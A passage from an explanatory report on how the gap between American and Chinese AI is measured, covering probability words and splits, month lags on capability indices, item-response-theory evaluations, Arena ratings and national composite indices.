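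An even split is especially ambiguous. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) studied why people who answer open questions about probability say 50 more often than expected, and concluded that many use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know. Lee's 50-50 for autonomous AI in 2023 could mean that he expected the two countries to be equally strong, or that he had no idea which would be ahead.

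### What people hear in a word or a number

Intelligence agencies have struggled with a similar problem since the early Cold War. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent, who worked on the CIA's estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their odds ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

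The board had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on what it meant. Experts who all say that China is "slightly ahead" could also mean different things, one 52-48 and another 70-30. Experience doesn't guarantee agreement. In a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional forecasters gave the word "likely" values from 8 to 64, with an average of about 48.

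Kent and a colleague tried to define phrases of probability in a table. Their first version had 11 phrases, but they found those distinctions far too fine for their evidence, so they cut the table to five levels with wide margins. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Some colleagues liked the table, others laughed at it, and Kent gave up on getting the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary.

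*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, now requires analysts to choose from seven bands of probability, including the 55 to 80% band for "likely" that Recorded Future borrowed. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines "likely" as about 55 to 75% and "highly likely" as starting at about 80%. A 78% chance is therefore "likely" on the American scale but falls between two terms on the British one. Both governments also separate the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence. An expert who moves a split towards 50-50 because the evidence is thin is mixing the two.

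Official definitions of probability words help only if readers see them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the analysts meant. When participants saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised the overlap to 39%, partly because fewer than half of participants clicked on it. Putting the numbers in brackets after the words raised it to 66%. On average, participants took "likely" to mean about 73%, so an analyst who used the word for a 60% chance would have led many of them to overestimate it.

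Readers can also mistake a probability for a share. *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* tested this with real forecasts of the 2022 French presidential election. Voters who saw each candidate's projected share of the vote became better at predicting the shares, while voters who saw each candidate's probability of winning became worse at it. A candidate can have a 90% chance of winning with 55% of the vote, and a reader who knows only the first figure may expect a landslide. Those voters knew which kind of number they were seeing, but someone who hears "90-10 to the United States" usually doesn't know whether it is a probability or a share.

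### The case for giving a rough number

Still, a rough split has advantages over the word "ahead". It quickly gives the direction and approximate size of a lead, and it commits the speaker to a more specific claim. If Lee had said only that the United States was ahead in business AI and would stay ahead, he would have left out his main prediction, that the lead would shrink a good deal, from 90-10 to 70-30. Numbers also reveal disagreements, since two people who agree that the United States is ahead may find that one means 55-45 and the other 90-10.

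Experiments on probabilities support giving numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and a combination of the two among 1,202 participants. Numbers led to better agreement about the intended meaning than words did, and adding words to the numbers did not improve it further. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its probability words between 2004 and 2011. Analysts resisted at first because they thought readers would take the numbers for calculations, but they got used to it. The organiser of the trial reported that people paid closer attention to the judgements.

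The analysts' worry was reasonable. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The British government still prefers words, on the grounds that most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data and a percentage would look too precise. Teigen notes that people tend to see a speaker who uses numbers as more expert, which is a problem if the speaker is guessing.

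This objection is stronger against splits than against probabilities. Everyone who understands probability knows roughly what a 60% chance of rain means, and researchers can check whether the listener's number matches the speaker's. A split of national strength has no agreed meaning. The experiments therefore support using numbers once the speaker has said what the split measures, but they do little to justify a 60-40 split given without that explanation.

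### What the speaker would have to add

ODNI asks analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that someone can later check whether they were right. A 60-40 split needs similar detail. If it is a share, the speaker should name the quantity, the year and the source of the figures, and say whether "Chinese" refers to where a system runs or who owns it. If it is a ratio of capability, the speaker needs to name a test and say whether the ratio compares right answers or wrong ones. If it is a probability, it needs a date and a rule for deciding who is ahead, including how to treat a tie. If it is a count of sub-fields, the speaker needs to publish the list before looking at who leads.

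If the number only stands for a phrase such as "slightly ahead", the speaker can say so and give the scale, for example that the phrase covers anything from 55-45 to 65-35. Readers would then know not to divide one number by the other.

Most of these additions fit in a sentence. "60-40 to China in perception AI" could become "Chinese companies will earn 60% of the two countries' combined revenue from face recognition software in 2028, and I would be surprised by anything below 50% or above 70%". Someone would still have to choose which market survey to trust, but by 2029 they could tell whether the speaker was right.

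## How is the gap between American and Chinese models measured, and why do the answers differ?

A lag in months has a clear meaning, which a 60-40 split usually lacks, but published lags still disagree. Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Soon afterwards, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind the best American models on one index and about five months behind on another. Both figures follow correctly from the scores, and they differ because the two indices combine different tests. Other choices of method can change a lag just as much.

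### How to calculate a time lag

The first step is to put all the models on one scale. No single test can do this, because the best recent models all score close to 100% on easy tests and the early models all score close to zero on hard ones. Epoch AI therefore combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

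The next step is to list each country's record-holders, the models that had their country's highest score when they came out. American models have set every overall record since 2023. The table lists recent record-holders, using scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| American record-holder | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 |
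| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 |

In the final step, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score as of a given day and calculates how long ago the best American score was last at or below it. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.55. It matched Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.2 Pro, so the lag was counted from the release of GPT-5.2 Pro and stood at just over seven months. Kimi K3 came out the next day and scored 157.33. It matched GPT-5.3 Codex but not GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag fell to 4.4 months. No Chinese model beat Kimi K3 in the following weeks, so the lag grew by a day each day and was almost six months by 1 September.

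Because the lag depends so much on the day it is measured, Epoch AI calculates it for every day and averages the results, which gives seven months since 2023. The longest lag was 14 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a Chinese model first matched it in May 2024. The shortest lag was four months.

That analysis uses scores up to about the end of 2025. Applying the same rule to the September 2026 scores gives an average lag of about six months for January to August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 7.7 months. This average is a little shorter than before, but it covers only eight months, so a single release can change it.

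Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag. If Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point more, it would have counted as matching GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag on release would have been 2.8 months instead of 4.4. Epoch AI can't measure scores that precisely. Its 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. The low end gives a lag of 5.3 months and the high end 2.8, without allowing for any error in the American scores.

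All of these lags are backward-looking, because they measure the time since American models were at today's Chinese level. scaling01 also calculated a forward-looking lag, the time Chinese models will need to reach today's American level. The analyst estimated an index score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026. By extending the Chinese trend line, the analyst projected that a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the release. The backward-looking lag from the same trend lines was six months.

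### Item response theory and CAISI's tests

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the month before, was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI and Epoch AI both build their scales with versions of item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Suppose two students sit different exams and both get 60%. Their marks alone can't show who is better, because one exam may have been harder. If enough other students have answered questions from both exams, an examiner can estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. Here the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

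CAISI uses the simplest version, in which each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, even if some models haven't taken every test.

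CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek's model solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6%. The gap in ability between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 is the same on both tasks, but the gap in success rates shrinks from about 43 percentage points to about 5.

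The results on individual tests show the same effect. The last column gives each gap as a percentage of the American score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 42% |
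| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 74% | 9% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 74% | 6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0% |

Someone could make the gap look small by picking the mathematics tests or large by picking hacking. The gap also depends on how the scores are averaged. A plain average of the nine scores puts DeepSeek's model 17% behind. If each of the five subject areas counts equally, as in CAISI's calculation, the gap is 24%, because the three mathematics tests then count as one area.

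DeepSeek's technical report put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Some of the tests were the same, but CAISI added others that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI called held-out and uncontaminated. A test is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data, which can raise the model's score without making it more capable. PortBench is CAISI's own test and is not public. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles private, though a few outside organisations may have seen them.

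In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered the next leading Chinese open-weight model, released on 16 June. It gave no lag in months but found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.6, which came out in February, just over four months before GLM-5.2. A scale with a single ability per model can't represent both results, so CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber.

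### Objections to CAISI's figures

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the rules on chip exports to China, and officials can cite a long lag as evidence that the controls work. But CAISI took reasonable precautions. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, ran DeepSeek's model with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced the developer's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also published its finding that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Outsiders cannot check PortBench while it stays private, but publishing it would let developers train on it.

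The held-out tests are weaker evidence of contamination than they look. DeepSeek's model trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench, which could mean it had trained on the public test. But GPT-5.4 mini, an American model that CAISI also tested, scored 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, almost the same as DeepSeek's 74% and 44%. Either both models were overfitted to the public test to a similar degree, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The second explanation is simpler, so the eight-month figure comes more from CAISI's use of harder tests than from any proof that DeepSeek's public scores are false.

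The choice of tests had a large effect on the overall result. In May, abstract reasoning made up a fifth of the weight, and the only test CAISI listed for it was ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek's model did badly. By July, CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning and fitted its scale to 15 benchmarks in four areas instead of 16 in five. On a plain average of areas, leaving out abstract reasoning would have cut DeepSeek's May gap to GPT-5.5 from 24% to 20%. Comparing the two reports to see whether China is catching up therefore mixes changes in the models with changes in the tests.

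The test conditions are also open to dispute. CAISI capped how much text each model could process on the agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. It acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices. In July it also switched off the outer safeguards that stop the leading American models from answering some requests. That makes sense for comparing what the two countries' developers can build, but it overstates what an ordinary customer can get from an American model.

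The biggest source of disagreement with Epoch AI is probably the date from which the lag is counted. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.24, just below GPT-5's 150, so the two organisations agree on which American model it resembles. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lag of eight and a half months. Epoch AI counts from the last day the American frontier stood at that level, and GPT-5 held the record for two months, so its lag is six and a half months. The best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index that April was Kimi K2.6, at 151.00, and using it instead of DeepSeek's model shortens the lag to about five months. The dating rule and the choice of Chinese model therefore account for more than three months of difference, even though the organisations agree on how capable DeepSeek's model is.

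### Why a 2.7% gap has no fixed meaning

The most widely quoted percentage comes from the technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It is based on Arena scores exported in March 2026, which were 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

Arena ratings resemble the Elo ratings of chess players. If two models differ by D points, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated one is

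1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 39 this gives 55.6%, the vote share of about 56% mentioned earlier. The percentage gap has no fixed link to that share, because the same point gap becomes a smaller percentage as models improve and their ratings rise. A 39-point gap is 3.9% of a rating of 1,000 and 2% of a rating of 2,000, but the predicted vote share is 56% in both cases.

The history is clearer in vote shares. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A gap of 300 points implies that people would prefer GPT-4 about 85% of the time. By February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind, which implies a nearly even split. The American lead had widened a little by March 2026, but a 56% share is still far below 85%.

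Some coverage compared percentages that measure different things. The Next Web set the 2.7% beside gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, but those older gaps were differences in scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the gap closed. The Arena ratings on both dates do show that it narrowed a lot, but the figures The Next Web compared don't show by how much.

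Arena also measures something narrower than ability, because voters choose the answer they like better and can't always tell which one is correct. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, argue that developers can test several private variants of a model before listing one publicly, and that some developers get much more Arena data to train on than others. Private testing and extra data could each raise a model's rating without making it better at other work. They could help either country, so it is hard to say whether they make the gap look larger or smaller.

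Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, also publishes the gap as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily reported that it had narrowed to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

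Neither article explains what the percentage is a share of. ChinaTechNews mentions that two Chinese models had entered the global ranking of LiveBench, a public set of tests, and the percentage may be based on those scores. If so, the scores have a true zero, unlike Arena ratings, but the percentage still depends on how hard the tests are. The published numbers don't show whether a fall from 15% to 3% came from Chinese progress or from American models running out of room to improve on the test.

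### How eight points became four months

Epoch AI has also estimated the lag for open-weight models from any country. Between January and late May 2026, they trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points on its index and by an average of four months. These figures seem inconsistent, because Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point rise would take almost seven months. At an earlier estimate of 15 points a year, it would take a little over six.

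Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding that one model has caught up with another. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every score each time. An open-weight model counts as level with an older record-holder if it beats that model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher than the record-holder's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

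On the scores used in that analysis, Kimi K2.6, for example, had 151.60 when it came out on 20 April, nearly two points below Gemini 3 Pro. By central estimates it hadn't caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag ran from 18 November and was five months. Under the rule, if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in as few as 5% of the redraws, it would count as level, and the lag would run from GPT-5.2's release on 11 December and be at most 4.3 months. The rule can also shorten the lag when testers have less evidence about a new model, because its redrawn scores vary more and it can more easily count as level with a better one.

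The remaining difference, between six months and six to seven, is small. The rate of 14 points a year is an average, and actual records jump whenever a company releases a model. The American record rose from 150.29 in October 2025 to 161.71 in April 2026, or about 21 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take less than five months. The gap in months therefore depends on which period the analyst uses to convert points into time.

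Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that the gap is between seven and 11 points, or six to more than nine months at the trend of 14 points a year. The "four months" estimate resolves uncertainty in the followers' favor and needs that caveat when quoted. The seven-month estimate for China uses a different rule, the one-point tolerance, so comparing it with the four-month estimate can't show that open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Chinese ones.

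### One model, several lags

For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated the gap using two indices, one from Artificial Analysis and one from Epoch AI, and two methods. The "nearest models" method counts from the American record-holders just above and just below Kimi K3. The "trend lines" method draws a smooth line through each country's records and measures the time between the lines.

| Index | Method | Lag in months |
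|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI | Nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Trend lines | 6.1 |

The choice of index matters more than the method here. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its index's weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. scaling01 considers that index a good guide to everyday usefulness but prefers Epoch AI's for general ability, because Epoch AI accounts for the difficulty of each test. Kimi K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. A business choosing a coding assistant could reasonably care about the shorter lag, while a government worried about scientific research could reasonably care about the longer one.

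Trend lines depend less on the date of a single release, but they respond slowly to a real change. If Kimi K3 marked a lasting jump in Chinese ability, a line through many older models would hide some of it. scaling01 also used a preliminary index score of 155.53 for Kimi K3, and Epoch AI later gave the model 157.33. The later score would not change the nearest American models in scaling01's comparison, but it would somewhat shorten the trend lag.

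Developers can also make the gap look smaller by leaving out subjects where their models are weak, even if every score they report is honest. Moonshot AI reported results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a week older, on 19. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills, none tested cybersecurity or long documents, and few tested serious mathematics.

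### Which models count

Analysts often use open-weight models to stand in for Chinese ones, which can make the Chinese lag look shorter or longer than it is. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, compared with seven months for Chinese models over almost the same period. The gentler catch-up rule may explain some of the difference, but open-weight models from the American company Meta also shortened the open-weight lag. Llama 3.1-405B scored 129 in July 2024, when the best Chinese model was at about 125.

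By 2026 most of the best open-weight models were Chinese, but China's best model was sometimes closed. In Stanford HAI's Arena data, the top Chinese model was ByteDance's closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, which scored ten points above the top open-weight model, GLM-5. Using the top open-weight model to represent China would have widened the measured gap from 39 points to 49.

Unreleased models cause a larger problem. Epoch AI warns that leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, so public scores may understate the gap. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the official launch. Counting from February would add six weeks to the lag of any Chinese model that later matched it. scaling01 also suspects that American labs were holding back even larger models, but outsiders know little about what Chinese labs haven't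 released. If both sides hold models back for about the same length of time, public scores measure the lag fairly well.

CAISI's May comparison covered publicly released American models, but its July report also gave results for the unreleased Mythos Preview. Including an unreleased model immediately widens the gap in points, but it affects a backward-looking lag only once a Chinese model comes close to it.

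Index-makers also revise old scores when they add test results, which can change the measured lag for a past date. In the scores that went with Epoch AI's seven-month average, no Chinese model was level with OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and the lag on 31 December 2025 was eight and a half months. In its September 2026 scores, Epoch AI had raised DeepSeek-V3.2 by almost two points, to within a point of o3, and the lag for the same day was under seven months. An analyst comparing an old lag with a new one should therefore recalculate both from the same edition of the index.

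### Testing one skill at a time

A general index can hide how models perform on the abilities that worry governments most. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills alone. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, co-founded Anthropic, but the figures are the institute's own.

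The institute used 70 tests of narrow cyber skills and matched GLM-5.2 most closely with Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. CAISI matched the same two models, which is reassuring, though the two institutes work together and may share some methods. Clark notes that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long series of steps.

The institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

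In July, Kimi K3's standing ranged from nearly level on a general ranking to far behind on hacking. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months and called the results preliminary, partly because their overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 was based only on the 41 Chrome tasks. But the second test separates the models so clearly that a different scale is unlikely to close the gap.

### Reports of a widening gap

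Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap was at a record low of 3% in October 2026, yet Tom's Hardware reported the next month that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The two claims are compatible because the 3% is based on tests that Chinese models had already taken, while the nine months is a prediction about models not yet built, which developers would have to train with fewer chips and less chance to distil American models.

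One measure can also change while another stays the same. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, the best American score on Epoch AI's index rose from 158.55 to 161.71. The gap to Kimi K2.6 grew by about 40%, from 7.6 points to 10.7. The backward-looking lag stayed at about five months, because it depends on when American models passed Kimi K2.6's level, not on how far they have gone since.

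Conversely, the measured lag grows when no one releases a new model. If no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3's score by 5 November, Epoch AI's rule would have put the lag at eight months, up from 4.4 in July. Such a rise could mean that the chip shortage was starting to slow Chinese developers, or only that the next release was late. If the lag stayed wider after the next major Chinese release, that would be better evidence of a slowdown.

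## How do national AI indices turn many indicators into one ranking?

Scores for the best models leave out most of what a country does with AI, such as training engineers, building data centres or using the technology in hospitals. A composite index tries to cover all of this with a single national score. Its makers choose indicators, measurable quantities such as the number of AI patents. They rescale the indicators to a common range, because a number of patents can't be added to an amount in dollars. Then they weight each one by importance and add up the results.

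Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford University, built an early index of this kind in 2018. His AI Potential Index combined measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and gave the United States 33 points out of 100 and China 17.

### One index, step by step

*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, October 2025), for example, scored the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4.

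They began by choosing indicators in seven areas, which they call dimensions. Their patent counts come from the World Intellectual Property Organization and the Chinese patent office, and their investment figures from the databases Crunchbase and IT Juzi. For talent they used LinkedIn and a Tsinghua University report, among other sources. Part of the policy dimension comes from Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, so any questionable judgement in that index carries over into this one.

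The next step was rescaling. Most index-makers use some version of this formula:

score = 100 × (value − low) / (high − low)

Indices usually set "low" and "high" to the lowest and highest values that any country has, so a country's score can fall even when its own value rises. Private AI investment in China grew by about 60% between 2023 and 2025, from $7.8 billion to $12.4 billion, while American investment more than quadrupled, from $67.2 billion to $285.9 billion. If the lowest country's investment is close to zero, China's score for investment falls from about 12 to about 4.

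Li and Yin avoided this by fixing the low and high values in advance, using what they call anchors, such as international benchmarks or policy goals. With anchors of zero and $300 billion, for example, China's $12.4 billion in investment would score just over 4 instead of under 3. But the score then depends on which anchors someone picks. If the high anchor were $50 billion and scores stopped at 100, China would get 25 for the same investment.

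In the last two steps, Li and Yin gave each dimension a weight and added up the weighted scores. They say the weights combine expert judgement with data, but they do not name the experts. The table shows their published results converted back to a scale of 0 to 100 for each dimension.

| Dimension | Weight | United States | China | Points added to the US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 57 | 52 | 1.0 |
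| Industry and economy | 20% | 74 | 56 | 3.6 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 86 | 67 | 2.9 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 60 | 58 | 0.3 |
| AI for science | 10% | 72 | 69 | 0.2 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 89 | 53 | 3.6 |
| Social impact | 10% | 41 | 70 | −2.9 |

Policy and governance has a tenth of the weight but accounts for about 40% of the American lead. On the 0 to 100 scale, the gap in technical performance is slightly wider than the gap in industry. Li and Yin put technical performance among the "relatively small" differences and industry among the largest because they compared the scores after weighting, and industry has more weight.

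Some of Li and Yin's scores are hard to explain from what they published. They report that American private investment in 2024 was nearly 12 times China's, yet China's industry score is three-quarters of the American one. Other indicators may have offset the investment gap, or the anchors may have compressed it, but Li and Yin don't publish the individual indicators or the anchor values, so a reader can't tell. They also scored seven regions of China and gave East China 71.7 for technical performance, higher than the score for China as a whole. That would be impossible if both figures measured the best available model on one scale, so the regional and national scores probably aren't comparable.

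Converting 68.1 and 59.4 into a split of about 53-47 would be unsafe because the index, like Arena's ratings, has no true zero. A score of zero only means that a country is at the low anchors. If Li and Yin had set those anchors higher, so that a country now scoring 40 on every dimension scored zero, the United States would get about 47 and China about 32. The split would then be 59-41, based on the same facts.

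### Three larger indices

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is probably the best documented of the national indices. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, and *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) presents the current edition. Stanford HAI plans another by the end of 2026. Tortoise Media, a British news company, published the fifth edition of its Global AI Index in September 2024. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), a government research institute, produces the third index with Peking University. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reported the latest results.

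| | Stanford | Tortoise | ISTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | November 2025 | September 2024 | July 2026 |
| Countries | 36 | 83 | 46 |
| Indicators | 42 in 2024, since streamlined | 122 | 41 |
| United States | 78.60 | 100 | 78.44 |
| China | 36.95 | 54 | 60.49 |
| Who set the weights | Four senior staff (2024 edition) | Not given in launch coverage | Not given in launch coverage |

The Stanford scores are from Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US* (2025), and the Tortoise scores from Coughlin (2025).

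All three put the United States first and China second, but their scores can't be compared with one another. On Stanford's scale, a country would score 100 by coming first on every indicator and zero by coming last on every one, so adding a weaker country would raise most of the other scores. Tortoise gave the United States exactly 100 in both 2019 and 2024. Zhang reported that China scored 58.3 in 2019. Tortoise appears to set the leader at 100 and score everyone else against it. If so, China's fall from 58.3 to 54 may only mean that the United States grew faster or that the indicators changed.

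The gap between the United States and China narrowed in the ISTIC index, from 22.02 points for 2023 to 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025, but widened in the Stanford index, from 30 points for 2023 to 42 for 2024. Some of the widening probably comes from Stanford's new set of indicators. Stanford's 2024 edition ranked the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023, but according to Outlook Business, the following edition ranked them sixth and seventh for the same year. If changing the indicators can move the United Kingdom three places, it could also have changed China's score.

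ISTIC has an interest in China scoring well, and its index is more favorable to China than the other two. One of its five dimensions is international cooperation, which Stanford's eight pillars don't include, and it measures activity in open-source projects, where China has gained quickly. Still, ISTIC has ranked the United States first in all seven years, and 刘 quotes one of its researchers on China's weakness in high-performance computing and original basic research.

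China's rank can fall much further when an index uses different indicators. In November 2026 the Swiss business school IMD published its *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026), which placed the United States first of 70 economies and China seventh, behind Denmark and the Netherlands. VietnamPlus' *Top 10 nước dẫn đầu thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh* (2026) reports that IMD used 88 criteria, 37 of which came from a survey of executives. China came first for efficiency and second for technology and infrastructure. It must have scored lower on the remaining factors, which include governance, where several European countries did very well.

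### How weights can pick the winner

Suppose an index covers only models and deployment. Country A scores 90 on models and 40 on deployment. Country B scores 70 and 80.

| Weights (models/deployment) | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 75 | 73 | A |
| 60/40 | 70 | 74 | B |

The lead switches when models get two-thirds of the weight. A leads at 67/33 and B leads at 66/34, though nobody could justify choosing one of these weightings over the other.

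Index-makers also choose whether to add the weighted scores, which lets A's 90 for models make up for its 40 for deployment. An index-maker who thinks good models are worth little if few people use them can instead raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The United Nations has combined the parts of its Human Development Index by multiplication since 2010. With weights of 70/30, multiplying gives A 70.6 and B 72.9, so B now leads, although A led when the scores were added with the same weights.

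Weights matter this much only when each country is well ahead on something important. In Li and Yin's index, the United States leads on six of the seven dimensions, and weighting all seven equally reduces its lead only from 8.7 points to 7.7. Putting China ahead would require raising the weight of social impact from 10% to about 31% and shrinking the others in proportion. Fattorini and colleagues make a similar point about the Stanford ranking. In their 2024 edition, about 30 points separated the top two countries and only nine separated third place from tenth, so small changes in weights could easily reorder the middle of the table but are unlikely to reorder the top.

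These indices therefore give some reason to trust that the United States ranks ahead of China, but they are less reliable on the size of its lead. Whether China scores half as high as the United States or nine-tenths as high depends mostly on the index makers' choices.

### What the indicators count

According to *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* (Wilkins, 2026), China received over 74% of the world's AI patent grants in 2024 and the United States received 12%. That is about six times as many, but Fattorini and colleagues found that China granted "nearly three times" as many in the previous year's data. One year's growth is unlikely to explain the difference, so the two counts probably use different definitions of an AI patent. Neither count shows whether anyone uses the patents.

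Paper counts have the same problem. China publishes the most AI research and now also receives the most citations, but ISTIC finds the United States ahead on highly cited papers at the top conferences. In Stanford's 2023 data, India ranked first for citations of AI conference papers. Few people would call India the leader in AI research, which suggests that the count includes many conferences that leading researchers pay little attention to.

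Even counts of models can mislead. American institutions produced 61 notable models in 2023 and 40 in 2024, while China produced 15 in both years. The gap shrank from 46 models to 25 because the American count fell, which does not mean that American models got worse.

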